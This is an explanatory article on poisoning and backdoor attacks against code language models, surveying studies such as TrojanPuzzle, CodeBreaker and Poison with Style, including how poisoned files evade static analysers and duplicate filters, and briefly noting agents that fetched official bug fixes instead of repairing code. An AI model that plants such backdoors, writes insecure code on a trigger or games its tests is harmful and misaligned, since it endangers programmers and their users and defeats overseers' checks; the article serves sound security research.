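# Malicious, insecure, biased and fake code from fine-tuned language models, and safety fine-tuning against it

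## How code models are trained, and where harmful examples can enter

A code model is a language model that completes or writes program code. Some are specialised for code, and others are general-purpose chatbots that also program. Early code models finished lines that a programmer had begun, and later ones answered plain-language requests. Since about 2025, programmers have widely used coding agents, which search a whole project, edit its files and run commands by themselves (Cursor, *Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026).

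Code models learn their behavior from examples. Fine-tuning changes that behavior by training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It is inexpensive, and it works with bad examples as well as good ones. After harmful fine-tuning, a model may write malware on request, leave security holes in ordinary programs, build discrimination into them, or produce code that only appears to work. Safety fine-tuning uses the same method to make a model write secure code or keep refusing harmful requests.

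### From public code to a finished assistant

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they feed the model an enormous body of text and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next token. A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. Much of the code comes from GitHub, a site where programmers publish their projects. The Stack v2, a public collection of such code, holds about 900 billion tokens in more than 600 programming languages, according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025). The makers of these collections remove duplicates, check licences and strip out personal data, but a file can pass all of those checks and still contain a security hole. Basic and Giaretta (2026) write in *From Vulnerabilities to Remediation* that relying on unverified platforms creates an opening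 for data poisoning, the planting of examples in training data to change what a model learns.

Qwen3-Coder-Next, a model whose weights anyone can download, illustrates the later steps. Qwen (2026), the model team at the Chinese company Alibaba, took a general model and continued its pretraining on trillions of tokens of code, web pages and GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to a project). An older, larger Qwen model rewrote the messier web pages and attempted synthetic programming tasks. The team discarded the failed attempts and trained the new model on the rest of this output. The new model can therefore learn any of the older model's flaws that the filter missed, even without an attacker.

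The next stage is instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on requests paired with the answers it should give. The Qwen team used an agent to run the code in candidate answers and dropped those that failed.

Preference training uses answers that the model can already produce. Qwen sampled several answers to each request, used a judging model to compare every pair for accuracy, usefulness and style, and fine-tuned on the ranking. Other developers use people's ratings. Code models can also be trained by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes code and training reinforces whatever passes the tests. This can go wrong even if no one interferes with the training. Some of Qwen's agents learned to fetch the official fix for a bug from the project's online history instead of repairing it themselves.

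Other people then train the finished model further. Cursor, which makes a code editor, built its Composer 2 from Moonshot's model Kimi K2.5 by adding more pretraining on code and then reinforcement learning. Customers without such resources can upload examples to a fine-tuning service, which trains a model on them and lets the customers use the result.

### What one more example does

Pretraining, instruction tuning and most customer fine-tuning all minimise the same quantity, the next-token loss:

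$$L = -\frac{\sum_t w_t \log p(u_t \mid u_{<t})}{\sum_t w_t}$$

Here $u_t$ is the token at position $t$, $u_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The weight $w_t$ is 1 for tokens that count and 0 for the rest. In pretraining, nearly every token counts. For fine-tuning on requests and answers, *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts only the answer's tokens, so the model uses the request as context but is trained to predict only the answer. The formula does not take the quality of the answer into account.

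Suppose a model has written the opening of a database lookup and gives a secure next line a probability of 0.80 and an insecure one 0.20. For simplicity, this example treats each line as a single token and ignores all other tokens. If the model is then trained on an example with the insecure line, the loss is $-\ln 0.20 \approx 1.61$. Training raises the model's raw score for the insecure line and lowers the score for the secure one, each in proportion to the error, $1 - 0.20 = 0.80$. With a step size of 0.5 on those scores, the probability of the insecure line rises to 0.36. A second identical example raises it to 0.51, and a third to 0.63. Real training makes far smaller changes across billions of weights, but in the same direction.

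Training sets usually contain both secure and insecure lines. If a share $q$ of the examples with a given opening continue insecurely, and the model gives the insecure line probability $p$, the average loss is $-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p)$, which is smallest at $p=q$. Training therefore moves $p$ towards the insecure share *for that opening*. If 1,000 examples share a common opening and 50 of them are insecure, $p$ moves towards 5%. If a rarer opening occurs 60 times and 50 of those examples are insecure, $p$ moves towards 83%, even though those 50 examples may be a tiny part of the whole training set.

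This is one reason not to rely on the poisoning rate, the share of training examples that are poisoned, as a measure of danger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs stays roughly constant as models and their clean data grow. A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, the trigger, is in the input. An attacker who plants one creates a rare context on purpose. The harmful code that follows the trigger is called the payload.

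The sums above leave out how training in one context affects a model's behaviour in others, which happens because the model uses the same weights in all of them. At the extreme, training on insecure code alone can produce broad misbehaviour outside coding, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

### Five answers to one request

Suppose a small lender asks for a program that takes loan applications from a web form, saves them in a database and scores each applicant.

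A secure answer checks what the applicant typed, passes it to the database strictly as data, and scores on income and repayment record.

An insecure answer gives ordinary applicants the same results, but it pastes the typed text into the database command, so an outsider can read or alter other people's records by typing the right text. This is SQL injection, entry 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard list of types of software weakness.

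The scoring also works in a malicious answer, but the program secretly copies every application to a stranger's server. A biased answer deducts points based on the applicant's nationality, even though it has no security hole and steals no data. A fake answer displays a score that never changes with the applicant's income, or relies on a package that doesn't exist.

Insecure code does harm only if someone exploits it, whereas malicious code does harm as soon as it runs. The distinction is less clear when an attacker trains a model to leave vulnerabilities deliberately. That code still counts as insecure here, because a careless programmer could have written the same line and the malice is the attacker's.

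Models also write insecure code without an attacker's involvement. Basic and Giaretta's review, which covers work up to January 2026, sorts the weaknesses that 21 studies found in model-written code into ten categories, and injection appears in 17 of the studies. In one early experiment, GPT-3.5 wrote six programs that were prone to injection flaws and failed to sanitize the input in any of them. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, compared six more recent models and found that insecure patterns persisted. A claim that poisoning made a model insecure therefore means little without the same model's rate of insecure code before poisoning.

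### Harming the innocent and helping the harmful

The lender's request was innocent, and any of the four bad answers harms the lender or its applicants. A model can also fail by writing ransomware for a user who asks for it, which harms other people rather than the user.

I would expect these failures to come apart, and

 they need different protection. A model that refuses every request for malware gives the lender no help, since a loan form is no reason to refuse. In the other direction, a model can write spotless database code and, when asked, spotless ransomware. Tian and colleagues study only compliance with harmful requests. The studies in Basic and Giaretta's ten categories concern weaknesses in the code that models write, whatever the models would refuse.

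### Who can introduce harmful examples

| Who | What they control | What they do not control | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor to public repositories | Code and comments in their own projects | Whether a developer collects the files, and all of the training | Programmers doing ordinary work with the model, and the people who use their software |
| Publisher of a dataset | Every request and answer in the set | Who downloads it, what else they mix in, how they train | Developers who train on the set, and their users |
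| Publisher of a model | Data, training procedure and finished weights | Later training and testing by others | Anyone who runs the model or builds on it |
| Customer of a fine-tuning service | The examples they upload | The original model and the provider's training procedure | Targets of the code that the model then writes, and other users if the customer offers them the model |
| User who rates answers | Their own prompts and ratings | The wording of the answers, and which ratings the developer uses | Later users of the updated model |

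Harmful examples can enter the training data without anyone meaning harm. A contributor can publish a careless line of code, and a customer can upload a dataset without knowing what is in it.

Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, distinguish data poisoning, where the victim does the training, from model poisoning, where the attacker alters the training procedure and hands over a finished model. In the table, only the publisher of a model can carry out model poisoning. Fendley and colleagues also note that many data-poisoning studies assume the attacker knows how the victim will train. A contributor to GitHub would rarely know that, so these studies may overstate how well such an attack would work.

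The evidence that harmful examples can enter through these routes is uneven. For pretraining, *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) cites earlier work showing that tampering with widely scraped web collections is practical and cheap. For fine-tuning services, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) lists attacks that undo a model's safety training through the upload interface, without access to the weights.

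User ratings can change a model's behavior, even though users can only approve or disapprove of what the model already wrote. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) produced measurable changes with a few hundred rated examples, and the changes persisted when honest feedback was mixed in. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined real conversations and found ordinary users praising a model to encourage it to carry out harmful tasks. A developer who trains on unfiltered praise would reward the model for complying.

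### LoRA, the cheap way to fine-tune

Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

$W_0$ is an original weight matrix. $A$ has only $r$ rows and $B$ only $r$ columns, and $\alpha$ controls the scale of their product. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning would adjust about 16.8 million numbers. With $r=16$, LoRA adjusts 131,072, or 1 in 128.

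Tian and colleagues used $r=16$ and $\alpha=32$ on models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, with 300 training examples each shown twice, on a machine with four consumer graphics cards. An individual could afford that, and the low cost helps defenders as much as attackers. The small matrices, together called an adapter, fit in a separate file that people can share and switch on or off.

### How researchers measure the damage

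The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test prompts on which the model does what the attacker wants. For a backdoor, the test prompts contain the trigger, and researchers also check clean performance, which is how well the model works without the trigger. For harmful requests, researchers must decide what counts as compliance. Tian and colleagues used a language model to score each answer from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (complete fulfilment) and counted a 3 or above as a success. A 3 means the model engaged with the request without clearly severe harm, so an ASR of 90% on this scale does not mean the model wrote working malware in 90% of cases.

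Pass@1 is the share of programming tasks for which the model's first answer passes the tests. Researchers often estimate it from several answers per task. If $c$ of $n$ answers pass, the estimate for that task is $c/n$. The usual test set in this literature is HumanEval, which has 164 short Python problems. It is old and easy, and the best models have scored above 95% on it, so it is mostly useful for checking whether fine-tuning has broken a model. Wu and colleagues point out that apparent gains on HumanEval often collapse under stricter tests, and that code can pass functional tests and still be insecure. Scores on harder public benchmarks can also be misleading. Cursor notes that OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug fixes, after finding that leading models could reproduce reference solutions from memory.

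Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a frozen process. Tian and colleagues measure it on 249 safe prompts from a test set called XSTest, as the share of full refusals among valid answers. They count gibberish as a failed attack in the ASR but exclude it from the over-refusal rate. A model wrecked by fine-tuning could therefore score well on both measures, and only a low pass@1 would reveal the damage.

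To detect insecure code, researchers often use a static analyser, a tool such as CodeQL that looks for weaknesses without running the program. These tools raise false alarms and miss real weaknesses. Suppose 200 of 1,000 programs are insecure, and the analyser catches 70% of those but also flags 10% of the secure ones. It flags 220 programs, close to the true total, but 80 of them are secure, and it misses 60 insecure ones. If a developer then trains the model on code that the same analyser approved, the security score can improve while the weaknesses it misses remain. An empty program also gets a clean report, so a security score should be accompanied by pass@1.

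Basic and Giaretta decline to compare rates of insecure code across studies because the tasks, datasets and set-ups differ too much. Comparisons from before and after fine-tuning within one study are more reliable.

Language models used as judges can assess things that no analyser covers, such as whether an answer amounts to a refusal. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* calls their performance unstable, and researchers test them by renaming variables or adding comments to see whether the verdict changes. Tian and colleagues had the judge score every answer three times and took the median. They then checked a random half by hand and agreed with the judge on every success or failure. Such perfect agreement is unusual, and it covers only the yes-or-no outcome, not the five-point score. Repeated scoring also reduces only random error, so it would not correct a judge that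 consistently mistakes confident, well-formatted code for working malware.

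## How poisoned public code makes a completion model suggest insecure code

A contributor to public repositories controls only the files in their own projects. Between 2020 and 2024, four research groups tested whether those files alone could make a completion model suggest insecure code to strangers. They succeeded with some types of security weakness and failed with others. The models they tested are small and old by current standards, so the success rates are out of date, but the mechanism applies to any model that learns by predicting public code.

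### From an altered file to an accepted suggestion

Suppose the small lender's programmer is writing the page on which a clerk reads each loan application. The program has to call a function to put the applicant's answers into the page, and both a safe function and an unsafe one are available.

Before the model is trained, an attacker who wants programmers to pick the unsafe function copies public files that use the safe one, swaps in the unsafe one and publishes the copies. The code around the call serves as the trigger, so the attack can affect anyone who writes similar pages. To target the lender, the attacker also adds to these copies a line that the lender's files share, such as a copyright notice. The attacker then publishes matching files that have the safe function and lack that line.

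A collector then gathers popular repositories and removes duplicates and unreadable files. This selection fixes the share of insecure examples for this context before the model learns from any of them.

Fine-tuning moves the model towards that share, so it suggests the unsafe function more often at that point in a page. If the altered files carry the lender's notice, the model can reduce its loss further by suggesting the unsafe function only after the notice. It learns to do this if it sees enough examples with and without the notice.

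Later, the lender's programmer reaches the same point in a page, and the model suggests the unsafe function. The page works in every test with ordinary names and addresses, so the programmer accepts the suggestion. Accepting it doesn't change the model, but if the programmer publishes the page, someone collecting public code later may gather it too, which would give the attacker another example without any more work.

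### Three weaknesses that look like ordinary code

*An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) bases its case studies on three weaknesses. Static analysers look for one by following data through the program, another by checking a fixed value, and the third by matching a piece of text.

The lender's page is an example of unsafe template rendering. Flask, a popular Python framework for websites, has a function that fills in a page template and by default neutralises any HTML in the values. A programmer can also call the underlying template engine directly, which inserts the values unchanged. An applicant could then type a script into the name field and have it run in the clerk's browser. This is cross-site scripting (CWE-79). The direct call looks ordinary because it uses the same engine and produces the same page for an ordinary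 name.

A program that fetches data over an encrypted connection normally checks a certificate to confirm who is at the other end. A single setting turns this check off, a weakness classified as CWE-295. The data still arrives and the connection is still encrypted, but an impostor can pose as the other party. Programmers often turn the check off while testing against a machine that has no valid certificate, so a reviewer has probably seen the line of code that does this many times.

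The remaining case is a service that listens on every network interface, which Yan and colleagues classify as CWE-200, the exposure of sensitive information. Any program that accepts connections must specify the address it listens on. If it listens on all of them, machines that shouldn't have access may be able to reach it. Many servers need this setting, so a reviewer can't tell whether it is a mistake without knowing where the program will run.

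### Weak encryption and chosen victims

The first attack of this kind used other weaknesses. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) trained two completion models on 2,800 popular Python repositories. One used the GPT-2 design and had over 100 million parameters. The other was a reconstruction of Pythia, an older type of network that Microsoft had deployed in its Visual Studio editor.

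For each weakness, the researchers added 800 files with an insecure choice, and in some cases also added 800 harmless files to keep the model's other suggestions intact. They taught the models to suggest ECB, an encryption mode that reveals patterns in the data because it turns identical blocks of data into identical blocks of ciphertext. They also taught them to suggest an outdated version of the protocol for secure connections, and too few rounds of hashing when turning a password into a key.

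The GPT-2 model never ranked ECB first among its suggestions before the poisoning, but did so in every test file afterwards. The rate at which it ranked the outdated protocol first rose from 2.2% to 90.5%, and the rate for the weak password setting rose from 0.6% to 77.4%. After poisoning, Pythia still never ranked ECB first, although its rate for the outdated protocol reached 39.5%.

A developer who measured only overall accuracy would miss the damage from poisoning. With or without poison, the developer's actual choice was among the GPT-2 model's top five suggestions about 93% of the time. But the poisoned models became less accurate at suggesting other features of the targeted modules. The average accuracy of their first suggestion fell from 60% to 50% for the encryption module and from 41% to 29% for the secure-connection module.

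Schuster and colleagues also tried to poison the suggestions for particular projects, which they identified by distinctive lines near the top of each file. Each attack on the GPT-2 model used 3,000 insecure and 3,000 secure examples. ECB then became the model's top suggestion in 49.5% of the targeted projects' files, but also in 22% of other projects' files. When the researchers fine-tuned the model themselves, the figures were 73.6% and 0.3%. An attacker who can only publish files therefore targets projects much less accurately than one who controls the training, and people outside the targeted project might notice the odd suggestions and expose the attack.

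### Hiding the poison from static analysers

A developer can use a static analyser to find the insecure calls in those files, then remove the files. In *TrojanPuzzle*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) moved the altered code into documentation text, which analysers usually ignore. The model can still learn from this text because the training loss counts every token in a file, including documentation that the computer never runs. In the attack the paper is named after, they also left out part of the insecure call and trained the model to fill the gap from the programmer's own file.

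The researchers fine-tuned CodeGen, an open family of models from Salesforce, on 80,000 Python files. They poisoned 160 of these (0.2%), using 16 copies each of 10 altered files. They tested four weaknesses: unsafe template rendering, SQL injection, path traversal (which lets an outsider read files outside the permitted folder) and a way of loading data that can run hidden commands. For each weakness, they took 40 unseen files, cut them off just before the secure call and asked for completions.

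The 350-million-parameter model produced the intended insecure code in at least one of ten suggestions for 41.9% of prompts when the poison was in plain view, 41.3% when it was in documentation text, and 20.4% with TrojanPuzzle. These are averages over the four weaknesses and three passes through the data. The original model averaged just under 4%.

"At least one of ten" is a generous measure. If each suggestion independently has probability $p$ of being insecure, the chance of seeing at least one in ten is

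$$1-(1-p)^{10}$$

which is already 40% when $p$ is 5%. Real insecure suggestions cluster in certain prompts, so the gap is usually smaller. When Yan and colleagues repeated the attack with the poison in plain view, 22 of 40 prompts produced an insecure suggestion after one pass, and 154 of all 400 suggestions were insecure.

Aghakhani and colleagues then doubled the fine-tuning set and kept the same 160 poisoned files. TrojanPuzzle's average success rate changed only slightly, from 20.4% to 20.0%. This fits the later finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. Longer training made the attacks less successful. For path traversal, the documentation attack's success rate fell from 77.5% after two passes over the data to 50% after ten. Earlier work on image classifiers had found the opposite, that poisoning becomes more effective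 with more training.

Poisoning did not worsen perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts ordinary code. After three passes of fine-tuning, the small poisoned models solved 14.6% of HumanEval problems within 50 attempts, about the same as the original model, while the small model fine-tuned on clean data solved 17.7%. Among the models with 2.7 billion parameters, the poisoned ones scored slightly higher than the clean one.

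Yan and colleagues point out two drawbacks, for an attacker, of hiding poison in documentation text. A developer who strips comments before training removes the poison, and the model's suggestions contain the insecure call undisguised, so an analyser can catch it. Their own attack, CodeBreaker, used GPT-4 to rewrite insecure code so that static analysers and GPT-4 itself missed the weakness in both the training files and the suggestions.

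They again fine-tuned the 350-million-parameter CodeGen model on 80,000 files with 160 poisoned ones, 20 of which were unaltered originals. For template rendering, after one pass, 178 of 400 suggestions were insecure when the prompt contained the trigger, and 2 of 400 when it did not. After three passes, the number with the trigger had fallen to 123. For certificate checks, 1,186 of 3,600 suggestions across all passes and sampling settings contained working insecure code, close to the 1,255 for template rendering. Perplexity and HumanEval scores were no worse than after clean fine-tuning.

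CodeBreaker also repeated the documentation attack on template rendering, and the attack did much worse than in the original work. It produced 25 to 32 insecure suggestions out of 400, compared with 154 to 162 when the poison was in plain view. CodeBreaker used an earlier version of the method, in which the trigger was a particular sentence in a comment. Aghakhani and colleagues later used the surrounding code as the trigger instead. Whether hidden poison works as well as visible poison therefore seems to depend on the trigger and the weakness.

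### When the hidden pattern is too hard to learn

TrojanPuzzle works only if the missing word appears somewhere in the victim's file. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) removed that restriction. Its model learned a rule that links a word in the trigger to a *different* word in the insecure call, so in principle any line that is common in the victim's files can serve as the trigger.

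They fine-tuned CodeGen models of three sizes for one pass on about 3 gigabytes of Python. In the main tests they poisoned 2% of the data, ten times the share in the previous two studies. The poisoned data contained several thousand near-copies of 40 real files for each weakness. The trigger was a licence line, and the table gives the share of all suggestions that were insecure when the line was present.

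| Weakness taught | 350 million parameters | 2 billion | 6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 64% | 77% | 73% |
| Weak encryption mode (ECB) | 57% | 69% | 13% |
| Unsafe data loading | 41% | 14% | 12% |
| Disabled certificate checks | 17% | 15% | 22% |
| Unsafe template rendering | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Too few hashing rounds | 1% | 1% | 0% |

The largest model suggested the weak encryption mode in 12% of cases without the trigger, so the 13% with the trigger means that the attack failed. The attack did not work for SQL injection even with the simpler method, in which the trigger and the call share a word, and the researchers did not try the harder method on it.

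The near-total failure on template rendering is surprising because CodeBreaker succeeded with the same weakness on the smallest of these models. Rubel and colleagues blame the insecure calls, which are rare ways of doing common tasks. Aghakhani and colleagues had already met this problem, finding the unsafe template call only 7 times in 18,310 repositories, compared with 504 times for the path traversal call. A model that has rarely seen a line initially gives it a very low probability. CodeBreaker's poisoned files contained the whole insecure passage, whereas the models that failed had to learn an unfamiliar call and the rule for completing it at the same time. I think this is the most likely explanation, though the shares of poison and the triggers also differed.

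Performance on normal completion again stayed much the same. The smallest model solved 5.5% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt after clean training and 5.1% to 5.3% after poisoning. The largest solved 11.6% after clean training and 11.9% to 12.6% after poisoning.

The researchers also tested an attack in which the attacker chooses the insecure line after training, through a coded comment in the victim's project. This attack needed 10% poisoned data and write access to the project, and it worked only over very short distances. They concluded that it had no practical use on models of this size.

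### Would a collector take the files?

Getting a repository noticed is cheap. Schuster and colleagues found that 600 stars, GitHub's version of a "like", placed a project among the top 5,000 in Python. In the conference version of their paper, Rubel and colleagues (2025) say a star costs around 2 dollars to buy, so 600 would cost about 1,200 dollars. They add that several well-known code collections, including The Stack, require no stars.

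Getting poisoned code past the cleaning of training data is harder. The experiments relied heavily on near-copies of a few files, which a good duplicate filter should catch. Rubel and colleagues therefore rebuilt their poison without near-duplicates and tried it on the smallest model. The attacks using path traversal, weak encryption and weak hashing (the last with the simpler method) still succeeded in 46% to 64% of suggestions, while those on data loading and certificate checks lost most of their effect. The researchers could not tell whether the missing copies or the unnatural mixture of functions in the new files caused the drop.

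The size of the poisoned code might also expose the attacker. The 800 files that Schuster and colleagues needed totaled 180,000 lines on average, and only 1.5% of repositories had more or bigger files. But a collector who dropped every repository with more than 180,000 lines would lose 42% of the training code.

Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, require a poisoned file to compile, behave like the original program and contain a trigger that is rare in normal code. Schuster and colleagues required only that a file parse correctly, reasoning that nobody runs training files. If a collector did run tests, many of Schuster and colleagues' files would fail, though an insecure call that does its ordinary job would still pass.

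All the experiments also guaranteed that the attacker's files were in the training set. A real developer may train on only a sample of the collected code, so an attacker would have to publish more files than the attack needs in the training set.

### Would the trigger turn up in real work?

TrojanPuzzle needs a particular word to appear in the programmer's file, and how often it already does depends on how narrowly the attacker chooses targets. In the data that Aghakhani and colleagues used, 98% of the files that called Flask's safe template function already contained the word. For SQL injection the figure was 37%. An attack on everyone who writes a certain kind of page can therefore rely on the word appearing in code that programmers write anyway.

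CodeBreaker separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones best when the trigger was a full sentence in a comment, which few programmers would type by chance. When the trigger was an ordinary import line, 157 of 400 suggestions were insecure after one pass with the trigger present, compared with 32 of 400 without it. Yan and colleagues suggest that familiar code is harder for the model to treat as a special signal.

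The licence line that Rubel and colleagues used occurs naturally in 0.13% of their training files, normally at the very top. Their models could read only 2,048 tokens at once, so in a long file the licence would be outside that range by the time the programmer reached the risky call. The researchers therefore inserted the line within 150 lines of the call. Models that read more text at once would remove this obstacle for attackers, which gave programmers some accidental protection in 2024.

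The success rates also measure only what the model suggests when a security-relevant call comes next, because the test prompts stop exactly where a programmer once wrote the secure call. The attack does not affect someone who never reaches such a point or who writes the call without asking for a suggestion.

### Would the developer notice?

Yan and colleagues had ten programmers use a coding assistant inside an ordinary editor in a laboratory. They averaged 5.7 years of experience, and six had a background in security. The researchers did not tell them what the study was about. Each used a poisoned model to write a small web application and a clean one to write a chat server.

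Nine of the ten copied in at least one of the two insecure passages without reviewing it carefully. The tenth made small changes because they were generally dissatisfied with the quality of assistants' code, and was concerned with whether the code worked rather than whether it was secure.

The study's ten participants worked in a laboratory and had little reason to worry about software that nobody would use. The poisoned and clean models also had different tasks, so the study can't show whether participants would have examined a plainly insecure line more closely. Still, the result makes it hard to rely on programmers to spot the problem themselves, particularly as CodeBreaker's disguised code looks less natural than a plain insecure call.

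An insecure suggestion also doesn't stand out as evidence of an attack. Two of the three real projects that Schuster and colleagues picked for their case studies already misused encryption. Unpoisoned completion models include insecure options among their top suggestions, and they are often almost 100% confident about routine lines of code.

Automatically checking the finished program would have helped against the attacks that came before CodeBreaker. In Yan and colleagues' comparison, static analysers and GPT-4 caught every insecure template suggestion from those attacks.

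### Do the results carry over to current models?

Model size alone does not determine how vulnerable a model is to poisoning. Aghakhani and colleagues found that attacks succeeded less often on a 2.7-billion-parameter model than on a 350-million-parameter one. The rate fell from 41.3% to 34.6% for the documentation attack and from 20.4% to 18.5% for TrojanPuzzle. In Rubel and colleagues' tests, the largest model was more vulnerable than the smallest to the path traversal attack but almost immune to the encryption attack. A more capable model may be better at learning a hidden rule, but it may also be more likely to write the secure call by default.

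The researchers measured the success rates above straight after the poisoned training. Developers now usually go on to add instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, any of which might weaken the learned association.

Some of the older studies pruned little-used neurons from a poisoned model and then trained it on clean code. In Aghakhani and colleagues' test of the documentation attack on path traversal, the share of prompts that produced at least one insecure suggestion in ten fell from 77.5% to 52.5%. In Rubel and colleagues' test on the same weakness, the share of suggestions that were insecure fell from 64% to 7%, no higher than the rate without the trigger. These results are only a hint of how much of a backdoor would survive a modern training process, because the attacks and measures differ.

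In 2026, Lee and colleagues studied which files an attacker should poison to compromise models that detect defects, recognise duplicate code and repair bugs. Earlier studies had picked files more or less at random from those that suited the attack. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, careful selection raised the attack's success rate on defect detection to 70.7% for one type of trigger and 73.9% for another. The study did not repeat the attacks on completion models.

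Those figures overstate the attack's effect, because defect detection has only two possible answers and an unpoisoned model already gave the one the attacker wanted more than half the time. The attack raised that rate by 14.0 and 18.1 percentage points. Choosing files at random raised it by only 3.9 and 2.4 points, so the choice of files made a considerable difference. If the same holds for completion, the studies up to 2024 understate what a careful attacker could do with 160 files.

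## Backdoors in instruction-tuned models and coding agents, and how many examples they need

A completion model suggests a few lines, and the programmer decides whether to keep them. An instruction-tuned model writes a whole function or program from a plain-language request, so the payload can be longer and the programmer has less of their own code to compare it with. A coding agent also runs commands. If a programmer at a small lender asks an agent to sort a folder of loan applications, a backdoored agent could download and run an untrusted program before anyone reads the code, using whatever access the programmer gave the agent.

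Hossen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of longer payloads in *Assessing Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities in Code Large Language Models*. In a set of coding requests and answers, they added malicious code to some answers, which still did their job, and put a trigger phrase in the matching requests. They fine-tuned open code models from three families, CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder2, on the mixture. With 81 altered examples, 0.5% of the set, the attack success rate for a model's first answer ranged from 76% to 86% across the families. Earlier work had only got a general-purpose chatbot to add a harmless printed message to its code.

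Stronger models have since replaced all three families. The attack also had a weakness unrelated to the models' age, since it required someone to put the trigger phrase into the request. A programmer is unlikely to type the phrase by chance, and an attacker who can edit the programmer's requests has easier ways to do harm.

### A formatting style as the trigger

*Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) uses code formatting as a backdoor trigger, so programmers supply the trigger themselves. Many programmers use a formatter, a tool that rearranges spacing and line breaks by fixed rules without changing what the code does. Tran and colleagues found that 68% of the top 100 Python projects on GitHub, excluding those that contain no code or take no contributions, enforce a formatting style. An attacker can learn a company's style from its public code. If that style is the trigger,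 nearly every request from the company's programmers contains it.

The attack is a form of model poisoning, and the attacker advertises the finished model as a secure coding assistant. Tran and colleagues had a language model write 119,125 Python scripts for 220 uses in 11 fields, such as healthcare and finance. They used CodeQL to sort the scripts into secure and insecure for five weaknesses: missing input checks (CWE-20), path traversal (CWE-22), command injection (CWE-78), cross-site scripting (CWE-79) and SQL injection (CWE-89). Command injection lets an outsider run commands on the machine.

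They fine-tuned the model in two rounds. In the first, it completed more than 100,000 real files in five formatting styles and learned to tell the styles apart. In the second, it trained on pairs of examples that began with the same code. One example had the code in the trigger style, followed by an insecure function, and the other had it without that style, followed by a secure function. As with the lender's copyright notice, the contrast taught the model to treat the formatting as the cue for insecure code.

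The main experiments used Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters, which led a public ranking of open code models in May 2025. The table gives the share of completions that CodeQL flagged as insecure. The synthetic tests resemble the training scripts, the relevant scripts are real code that involves the risky operation, and the random scripts are real code of any kind.

| Weakness taught | Synthetic, with trigger | Synthetic, without | Relevant, with trigger | Relevant, without | Random, with trigger |
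|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing input checks | 94.9% | 3.2% | 90.9% | 5.8% | 46.8% |
| Path traversal | 87.6% | 12.8% | 64.8% | 5.4% | 29.8% |
| Command injection | 93.0% | 24.4% | 80.9% | 3.6% | 30.8% |
| Cross-site scripting | 94.1% | 17.7% | 95.2% | 9.5% | 83.2% |
| SQL injection | 67.2% | 25.3% | 35.3% | 1.1% | 1.0% |

Before poisoning, the same model wrote insecure code for 1.9% to 16.9% of the synthetic prompts in the trigger style, so the poisoning caused most of the effect. Without the trigger, the poisoned model was about as secure as the original on most tests. A developer who tests only unformatted code would therefore find it hard to notice the backdoor.

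The success rate for cross-site scripting on random scripts looks suspiciously high, because the original model never wrote this weakness there and most programs don't build web pages. The poisoned model was probably adding web code that the task didn't call for, which a programmer would notice sooner than one careless line. SQL injection worked on synthetic scripts but only about a third of the time on relevant real ones. Tran and colleagues attribute this lower success rate to the original model's thorough safety training.

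A fixed trigger phrase did worse than the style in most comparisons. For missing input checks, the phrase reached 84.0% on the synthetic tests and 7.2% on random scripts, compared with 94.9% and 46.8% for the style. Tran and colleagues took the phrase from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study of backdoors that survive safety training. They suggest that a style is easier for the model to recognise because it runs through the whole file.

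Tran and colleagues used CodeQL both to choose the insecure training examples and to score the results. They defend this as a way to avoid bias between tools, but it means that every success in the table is a completion that CodeQL flagged. A developer who ran the same checks on the finished program would see the warnings. CodeBreaker's disguised code, by contrast, was meant to evade such tools. Tran and colleagues also report that their attack remained effective against CodeShield, another scanner for model-written code.

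### What the poisoning cost, and what failed to remove it

Poisoning also made the model worse at ordinary programming. On the first attempt, the original solved 85.4% of HumanEval problems and 90.5% of those in MBPP, another set of short Python tasks. After training on code with missing input checks, it solved 80.0% and 83.6%. Tran and colleagues' abstract puts this drop at less than 5%, but their own figures show drops of 5.4 and 6.9 percentage points. The model trained on code vulnerable to SQL injection dropped by 11.6 points on HumanEval. The average loss across the five weaknesses was 6.0 points on HumanEval and 7.6 on MBPP. The *Poison with Style* summary on the website of ICML, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, describes normal performance as barely affected. That understates the losses, although someone who downloads only the poisoned model has no original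 to compare it with.

Tran and colleagues then tried several defences. Telling the model in every prompt to avoid the weakness changed the attack's success rate by less than half a percentage point. For methods that needed more computing power, they used a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. Further fine-tuning on 8,000 secure scripts left the attack's success rate at about 98% for missing input checks and reduced it from 72.4% to 60.2% for SQL injection. For command injection, the same fine-tuning nearly doubled the share of insecure code when the trigger was absent, from 22.3% to 41.6%.

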